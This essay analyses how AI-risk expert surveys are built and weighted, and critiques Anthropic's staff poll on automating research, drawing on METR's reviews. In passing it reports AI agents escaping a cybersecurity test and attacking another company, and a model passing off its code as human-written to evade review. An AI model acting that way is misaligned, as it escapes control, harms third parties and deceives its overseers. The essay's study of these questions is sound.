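In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts found that women replied at about two thirds of the usual rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People whose first degree was from Asia replied at 84% of the usual rate and gave higher estimates of the risk, so the overall estimate would have been higher if more of them had replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that surveys of AI researchers may also include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

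The fourth survey probably has too few people from frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to choose whom to survey. So the survey largely misses the people Palisade interviewed. We can't tell whether this makes its estimates too high or too low. The insiders who speak in public give high estimates, but they chose to speak and may not be representative. The answers were also 21 months old when the survey came out, and insiders had seen several generations of new systems by then.

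How a survey asks about risk can matter as much as whom it asks. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. That is compatible with AI Impacts' results, since someone can put the risk at 10% and still worry more about false information.

### Does knowing about AI safety make people worried?

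When experts disagree, one option is to listen mainly to those who know the AI safety literature. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives some support for this. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. Although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought that such risks are generally overstated.

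Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Only 21% said they knew this term well or fairly well. People who knew it better tended to agree less that the risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

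He may be right, but the correlation would look the same if worry led people to read about AI safety. The correlation is also weak. Squaring it shows that familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

People's jobs could explain most of the correlation. Safety researchers learn such terms at work, and they probably chose the work because they were worried about AI's risks. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety, which also funded the study. The sample seems to have included only seven safety researchers, because their average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, such as 1.57 and 1.86. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the claim that the risks are overstated at 1.57, while academics rated it at 3.27 and people in industry at 3.57. If these seven averaged 3.5 on the familiarity scale, which runs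 from 0 to 4, the difference between them and everyone else would by itself produce a correlation of roughly −0.15 to −0.2.

Field also ran an experiment, which can separate cause from effect. He randomly assigned people to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but which text people read made no significant difference. This is weak evidence against Field's explanation, because only 87 people reached this part of the study and the reading took less than five minutes. With about 22 people per text, a simple comparison of ratings afterwards would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale.

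An organiser who admits only people who know the safety literature will therefore get a more worried panel. That panel might also be better informed, but Field's data can't show whether it is.

### "Most AI researchers" in November 2026

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in early November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is probably the survey of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran online between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% wanted to slow development. If it is the same survey, the two figures are consistent as long as another tenth or so wanted to stop development altogether.

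The majority would then be fifty or sixty people. Even with a random sample of 103, a result of 55% would be compatible with anything from 45% to 65% among researchers in general. Of the respondents, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 9.7% expected it to be extremely bad.

AI Impacts had asked a much larger group a similar question in December 2024, about which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Of the researchers, 34% chose a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. Opinion may well have changed since then. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face, and in September Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace. But Cybernews also surveyed different people and asked a different question, so nobody can say how much of the apparent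 change came from the news.

### Catastrophe by 2030: above 20% or below 1%?

The largest gap between AI panels concerns catastrophe by 2030. The MIT panel, which recruited partly through referrals and a public form, gave a mean probability of 21.5% for catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone. LEAP's median expert gave 0.3% for an AI catastrophe of any kind, which is 72 times lower. The panels answered very different questions, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that MIT recruited pessimists.

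| Panel | What had to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, no new protections | More than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable intangible harm, from one type of risk | Mean 21.5% |
| MIT, "pragmatic" protections | The same | Mean 12% |
| LEAP, by 2031 | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | About 16%, calculated from two medians |
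| LEAP, by 2030 | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | Median 0.3% |

The estimates from LEAP's experts depend heavily on how the event is defined. Their probability rises about fiftyfold, from 0.3% to 16%, when the event changes from the death of a tenth of humanity to 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, although the forecast periods differ by only one year. MIT's thresholds for deaths and money lie between these two, so LEAP's experts would presumably have given them a probability between 0.3% and 16%.

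If their answer were close to 16%, little disagreement would be left to explain. MIT reports means, while LEAP's figures are based on medians. In AI Impacts' surveys, the mean was about three times the median in 2023 and nearly twice the median in 2024. MIT's higher figure also assumes that nobody adds new protections, while LEAP's experts could expect some. Finally, MIT counted intangible harms, which LEAP's two questions left out.

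But most of LEAP's 16% may come from events that kill 50 or 100 people, which are much easier to imagine than a loss of $100 billion. If LEAP's experts would give only 1% to MIT's definition, the two panels would still differ by a factor of 12 to 21, and the choice of panel could explain much of that difference. Nobody has put MIT's question to LEAP's panel or LEAP's question to MIT's panel. Either would take little effort and would show far more than comparing the published figures again.

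The 2022 tournament allows a cleaner comparison because its AI experts and superforecasters answered the same two questions about AI's effects by 2100. The experts' median answer was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction. The median for catastrophe was 4 times the median for extinction among the experts and 5.6 times among the superforecasters. The choice of people therefore mattered slightly more than the choice of definition, though MIT's and LEAP's definitions differ more from each other than these two do.

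Superforecasters are sometimes less cautious than experts. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, they expected an eight-hour time horizon two years earlier than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the public's median answer was 2037, nine years later than the superforecasters'. All three groups saw the same wording, so the gap comes from differences between the people who answered.

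### How many experts is a panel worth?

A panel's size is a poor measure of how much information it provides, because experts with the same background tend to make the same mistakes. The panel's effective number of experts is the number of fully independent experts who would provide as much information.

Suppose n experts each forecast the year in which general intelligence will arrive. Each expert's error is zero on average and has variance s². Any two experts' errors have a correlation of r, so their covariance is rs². The error of the panel's average forecast is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Its variance includes each expert's own variance once and the covariance of each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs:

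variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²]/n² = s²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n

The average of m independent experts would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number of experts = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler published this result in 1985. The table applies it to panels of five and twenty experts, and to panels as large as MIT's and AI Impacts'.

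| Number of experts | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 272 | 272 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,580 | 1,580 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

As n grows, the effective number of experts approaches 1/r. With a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most two independent experts, and with a correlation of 0.2, at most five.

Adding more experts of the same kind to a panel helps little, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between people. Suppose a typical expert's forecast of the year is wrong by 10 years, and half of the variance in the error comes from an assumption that everyone on the panel shares, for example that computing power will keep growing at its present rate. The average of 20 such forecasts will typically be wrong by 7.2 years, and the average of a million by 7.1.

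As with economists' forecasts, shared errors don't show up in the spread of answers, so an organiser can't estimate the correlation from the answers alone. In this model the observed variance between experts is on average only s²(1 − r). With a typical error of 10 years, the forecasts would have a standard deviation of about 7 years if r is 0.5 and only 4.5 if r is 0.8. The panel with more shared error therefore appears to agree more, although its average is less reliable. To estimate r, an organiser has to check, on questions whose answers are now known, whether the experts were wrong in the same direction, as they often have been on AI.

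*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment in which 241 models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human researchers. According to the paper, these are not independent judgements, because the models probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. If the correlation of their errors were 0.9, the 241 answers would carry only as much information as 1.1 independent forecasts. The models' median might therefore repeat the human researchers' 10% rather than independently confirm it.

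### Recruiting different people

Suppose an organiser has 20 panelists from one professional community, whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. Adding a twenty-first panelist from that community would raise the effective number of independent experts by only 0.004, from 1.905 to 1.909. Adding an equally accurate expert from another field, whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 with the others', would raise it by about 0.15 in a plain average. The gain would be about 0.67 if the organiser gave the newcomer about a third of the total weight, instead of the one twenty-first she gets in a plain average.

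The same arithmetic can guide recruitment. Twenty experts, ten from each of two communities, with a correlation of 0.5 within each community and 0.1 between them, provide as much information as 3.1 independent experts. Four people from four different communities, with a correlation of 0.1 between any two, provide the same amount. An organiser who can hold only a few long interviews may therefore learn as much as one with a larger panel, provided they choose people who have learned about AI in different ways.

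All of this assumes that newcomers are as accurate as the people already on the panel, and the strongest argument for relying on insiders is that newcomers may not be. If an outsider's errors are typically twice as large as an insider's, her best weight falls to about 8% and she raises the effective number by only 0.1. Someone who has never used the newest systems might be that much less accurate about next year's capabilities. She is less likely to be that far behind in judging whether governments would react to a disaster in time, or how far a cyberattack would spread through a hospital network. It makes sense to rely more on insiders to estimate what the systems can do, and to bring in other people to estimate their effects on the world.

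Experts' job titles are a poor guide to whether their estimates are independent. An economist and a computer scientist who follow the same writers on AI may share more errors than two computer scientists who disagree about whether present methods can produce general intelligence. Before inviting experts, an organiser could ask which evidence and arguments their estimates depend on, and choose some who rely on different ones.

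A mixed panel, such as LEAP's, will usually look more divided. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that when LEAP's experts estimated the probability that AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less. An organiser who wanted a narrower range could have produced one by inviting fewer kinds of experts.

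Reporting each group's answers separately also helps. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an early poll by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. One group came from conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose participants were committed to the view that AI research should return to that goal. Another came from a Greek professional association that admits only published AI researchers. Response rates differed between the groups, so an average of all the replies would have depended partly on which group was most willing to reply. An organiser can avoid this by setting each group's weight before any answers arrive.

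## When an AI developer polls its own staff

In February 2026 Anthropic based a safety judgement mainly on a survey of 16 of its own technical staff. It asked them whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, and reported that none thought so. METR reviewed the judgement and agreed, but thought the survey provided little evidence for it.

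### Why Anthropic asked its employees

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which reports the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a threshold that a model crosses when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic worries that such models could speed up AI research until the company's methods of assessing risk no longer work.

The company had built automated tests to rule this out, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't do a researcher's job. But Opus 4.6 passed most of them. Anthropic felt confident that a model scoring below 0.6 on a set of scaled-down research tasks was under the threshold, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. In another test, it made a piece of code run 427 times as fast with the help of experimental software. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold gain. Because passing didn't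 show that the model could do the whole job, the tests were no longer informative.

People who use a model every day can see what such tests leave out. Test tasks have a clear goal and a score, which a researcher's weekly work often lacks. Anthropic's staff reported that Opus 4.6 couldn't manage a typically ambiguous week-long task by itself, didn't understand the organisation's priorities, and missed the effects of changes that no test covered. Several thought it had enough "raw power" for the job, and said it sometimes finished a week of entry-level work in less than a day with some help. Few outsiders could have known this when the model came out. These comments are more useful than the yes-or-no answers because other people can check them by giving the model a similar task.

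Anthropic's earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time the company also surveyed people from general research channels and staff who maintain infrastructure. It acknowledges that people who have used a model less are also less able to judge it.

The survey's result also had limited consequences. Above the threshold, Anthropic's policy would have required a level of security that the company already had and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic called the result a "gray area" and prepared a report on that risk anyway. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi reacted to the use of a staff survey with "Yikes", although he agreed with the decision to release the model and thought other developers' systems were worse.

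### From five of 16 to none

The employees did not all agree at first. The table shows their initial answers and how METR later described the result.

| Could Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher? | First answers | After Anthropic's follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (below 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

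Anthropic contacted the five people who had not answered "unlikely". It had good reason to, because several had given other answers that were inconsistent with this one. Some thought the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, and some said it had hardly sped up their own work. According to the system card, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published later that month, didn't mention the five in its summary of the survey and stated that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

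That sentence wasn't accurate. When METR asked for details, Anthropic said that one of the five had never directly said the model was below the threshold. The company had counted this person as a "no" because he or she "was clearly answering something different". If so, the response should have been counted as missing.

The larger problem is that Anthropic checked for mistakes only among the employees who said a replacement was likely. Suppose that 4 of 16 employees think a replacement is likely and 12 don't, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. Six people will then tick "likely", three of them by mistake. If the company talks only to those six, it will correct the three mistakes and report that three people think a replacement is likely. Three is closer than six to the true figure of four, but the company will miss the person who ticked "unlikely"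 by mistake. In the actual survey, Anthropic could have asked the other 11 employees the same questions, especially any who said that the model had greatly increased their productivity. Delphi organisers who ask only the outliers to defend their answers run a similar risk.

An employee may also find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation with a colleague than on a form. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but found no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

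### METR's two reviews

METR published two versions of its assessment in May 2026. The original covers the risk report as METR received it. The updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), assumes that Anthropic will correct the sentence about the 16 participants and add that the survey asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model. The risk report had left out the word "modest". METR recommends reading the original version of its assessment.

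Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was "very low". METR's main objection to the survey is that its answer options were too coarse to support that conclusion. The lowest option was "below 50%", so an employee who put the chance of a replacement at 45% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them expected it.

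METR considered the wording a smaller problem. Anthropic put "ASL 4", its name for its next and stricter level of safeguards, in the survey's title, and told employees in the opening lines that their answers would help the company rule that level in or out. The most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so respondents could see what the organisers expected. METR also considered the small sample a minor issue, but objected more strongly to Anthropic's reliance on people's judgement of how AI affects their own work.

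Two of METR's objections would apply even if the survey had been perfect. First, AI progress might accelerate enormously without any human researcher being fully replaced, because an AI system could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. Second, Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and METR wanted to see an argument that AI would automate AI research before, say, dangerous biology.

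METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous field of science. METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in the risk report. Its tests and the record of public use are a sound basis for a verdict in May, but they offer little help to a company deciding in February whether to release a model, because the months of public use come after the release.

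Anthropic could also veto publication of METR's reviews. It removed nothing, and the published reviews are quite critical, so there is little reason to suspect that it softened this one. METR could also say publicly that a review was under way, which would have made a veto embarrassing. But a reviewer who needs permission to publish may become more cautious without being asked, and in future METR wants the company to be able to remove only sensitive information.

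### What 0 of 16 can support

Suppose Anthropic had chosen the 16 employees at random from a large technical staff, and that a share p of the whole staff thought a replacement was likely. The chance that none of the 16 would hold this view is (1 − p)¹⁶. The largest share that still leaves at least a 5% chance of this result satisfies

(1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 17%

Even if every answer had been a clear "no", up to about one in six of Anthropic's technical staff could have disagreed. Leaving out the person who never answered directly raises that limit to 18% (0 of 15). The first answers give 5 of 16, or 31%, with a 95% range of 11% to 59%. The follow-up therefore changed the result much more than leaving out that person did.

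Anthropic didn't choose the 16 respondents at random, and the statistical limit doesn't account for that. If people who distrust the model rarely read the channels where the company recruited, or if the model's most enthusiastic users were too busy to reply, a larger survey conducted the same way would have the same bias.

More importantly, the 17% describes employees' beliefs, not the model's abilities. If Anthropic had surveyed 1,600 randomly chosen people and all of them had answered "below 50%", the limit on the share who disagreed would have fallen to about 0.2%, but each person could still have put the probability of a replacement anywhere from zero to just under 50%. METR was therefore right to treat the coarse answers as a more serious fault than the sample size.

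All 1,600 could also be wrong together, because colleagues tend to share errors. If those errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 16 employees would provide only about as much information as two independent experts.

### Whether people can tell how much AI helps them

METR's doubts about self-assessment come from a randomised trial it published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had reduced their time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

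The programmers had just done the work themselves and still got the direction of the effect wrong. Anthropic's question was harder, because employees had to imagine what the model could do after three months of improvements to its tools. METR is especially sceptical of such estimates from people who haven't used a model for long. According to Anthropic's risk report, some of the staff's experience was with earlier versions of Opus 4.6.

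The trial's 19% figure is now out of date. In February 2026 METR reported on a second round, in which programmers who had returned from the first took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the true figure could have been anything from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers the estimate was 4% less. METR thought these numbers probably understated the benefit, because some people refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. AI probably sped up many programmers by then, but the second round doesn't show that they had become better at judging by how much.

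The trial is also hard to use as evidence against Anthropic's conclusion, because its participants thought AI was more useful than it was. If Anthropic's employees made the same mistake, they overestimated Opus 4.6, and the case for "unlikely" is stronger than the survey suggested. The survey's wording and the selective follow-up biased the result the other way, toward "unlikely". Nobody knows which effect was larger, so the trial is a reason to give the survey less weight rather than to adjust its result up or down.

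Counting output doesn't reliably measure productivity either. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code a day as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality.

### Later models and reports

Anthropic repeated the survey for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, and published the system card in April 2026. One of 18 employees thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as they had before, but this time it left the answers unchanged. This is an improvement because readers can see the disagreement and judge the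 company's explanation for themselves.

If the four and the one were different people, five of 18 gave a worrying answer, or 28%. For Opus 4.6, it had been five of 16, or 31%, although Mythos Preview was clearly the more capable model. Employees may have raised their standards, or the difference may be noise. Samples this small can reveal only a very large shift in opinion. At least 13 of the 18 would have had to give a worrying answer for a standard statistical test to show a significant increase. A survey meant to warn of an approaching threshold should be able to detect a smaller change.

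The survey also mattered less this time. Under its policy, Anthropic now had to determine whether AI could replace its researchers as a whole, or double the pace of AI progress. The company decided that Mythos Preview could do neither, mainly because it had used the model extensively and the model didn't seem close to replacing researchers. The executive responsible for its safety policy made this judgement by talking to staff and observing their work. Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for it. In effect, one person's judgement had replaced a panel of 18. That person may well have been better informed than anyone on the panel, but other people can at least count the answers to a poll.

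To make the judgement easier to check, Anthropic published examples of the model's mistakes. In one case, Mythos Preview confidently gave two contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's software worked. A user then asked it to run a simple test, and the software accepted the input the model had just predicted it would reject. Such examples are good evidence that the model made mistakes a careful researcher would avoid, but they don't show how often it made them, because Anthropic had looked for failures that represented wider problems and were easy to share.

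Staff testimony also supported another part of the case. Anthropic's own index of model capabilities had begun to rise between 1.9 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts split the trend. To find out whether AI had caused this, the company interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said AI had given them little help. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and the hardest to substantiate in public. It also investigated several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself, and found the contributions were smaller than people had first thought. Anthropic recognised that checking only the positive claims could bias the result, a weakness also present in its follow-up on Opus 4.6.

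Employees estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic argued that overall progress had still less than doubled, because research also needs computing power, and that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, these figures imply an exponent of about 0.19, and a fourfold productivity gain would make progress only 1.3 times as fast. If employees exaggerated as much as the programmers in METR's trial, who thought they were about 1.5 times as fast as they really were, the true productivity gain would be a factor of 2.7, and progress would still be 1.2 times as fast. But if the exponent were 0.5, a fourfold gain would double the pace of progress. The conclusion that progress has less than doubled therefore depends much more on Anthropic's estimate of how productivity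 affects progress than on the survey.

In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 again concluded that the model was well below the level of the company's engineers, and reported that METR's tests were consistent with this. The card also describes new failures, including one in which the model tried to pass off its code as human-written to avoid a second review.

By August, a new Anthropic risk report described signs that the models' ability to automate research was accelerating, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Webull reports that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though it had not yet doubled its speed, and that it rated the risk from automated research as "low", up from "very low" in February. Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than it had been in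 February because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that an independent trust that helps oversee the company could have requested an outside review of the report but hadn't.

METR later found that development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. This doesn't necessarily contradict the August report, because Anthropic was asking how much of the increase came from AI, and more staff and computing power can also speed up development.

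### How to run a better poll

METR doesn't want developers to stop asking their employees. It has used surveys itself, and between February and April 2026 it surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI at work. For Anthropic's poll it recommends

- an answer close to "very low", such as a chance below 1%, or a blank space for any percentage
- a larger sample, with details of how each person had used the model and for how long
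- neutral wording that doesn't tell employees which abilities the company expects to be missing.

It also recommends publishing other evidence that might give earlier warning, such as how quickly AI algorithms become more efficient and how much the company spends on the various inputs to AI research.

Letting employees write in a percentage would help most. Suppose 15 employees answer 2% and one answers 60%. The average is 5.6%, and the company knows whom to ask for reasons. With the original options, it would have seen only that 15 people answered below 50% and one above, the same result as if the 15 had all thought the chance was 45%. People may struggle to tell 1% from 3%, but they can surely tell either from 45%.

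Several changes would address the problems in the follow-up. Someone outside the team that wants to release the model could run the poll and keep the names confidential. If answers seem confused, that person could ask everyone the same clarifying questions, then publish the answers from before and after. If an employee never gives a clear answer, the table would record that. A few outside researchers with access to the model could answer the same questions, which would help show whether employees share a blind spot.

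Employees' answers can also be checked later, because the question about Opus 4.6 had a three-month deadline. By early May 2026, Anthropic could have checked whether anyone had turned the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. METR's evidence suggests that nobody had, in which case the 11 people who first answered "unlikely" were right. If the poll had asked for percentages, the company could have given more credit to someone who said 2% than to someone who said 45%. Scores for one model would mean little, but Anthropic now releases models every few months and could add a few seed questions to each poll. After a few rounds, it would know which employees tend to overestimate or underestimate its models.
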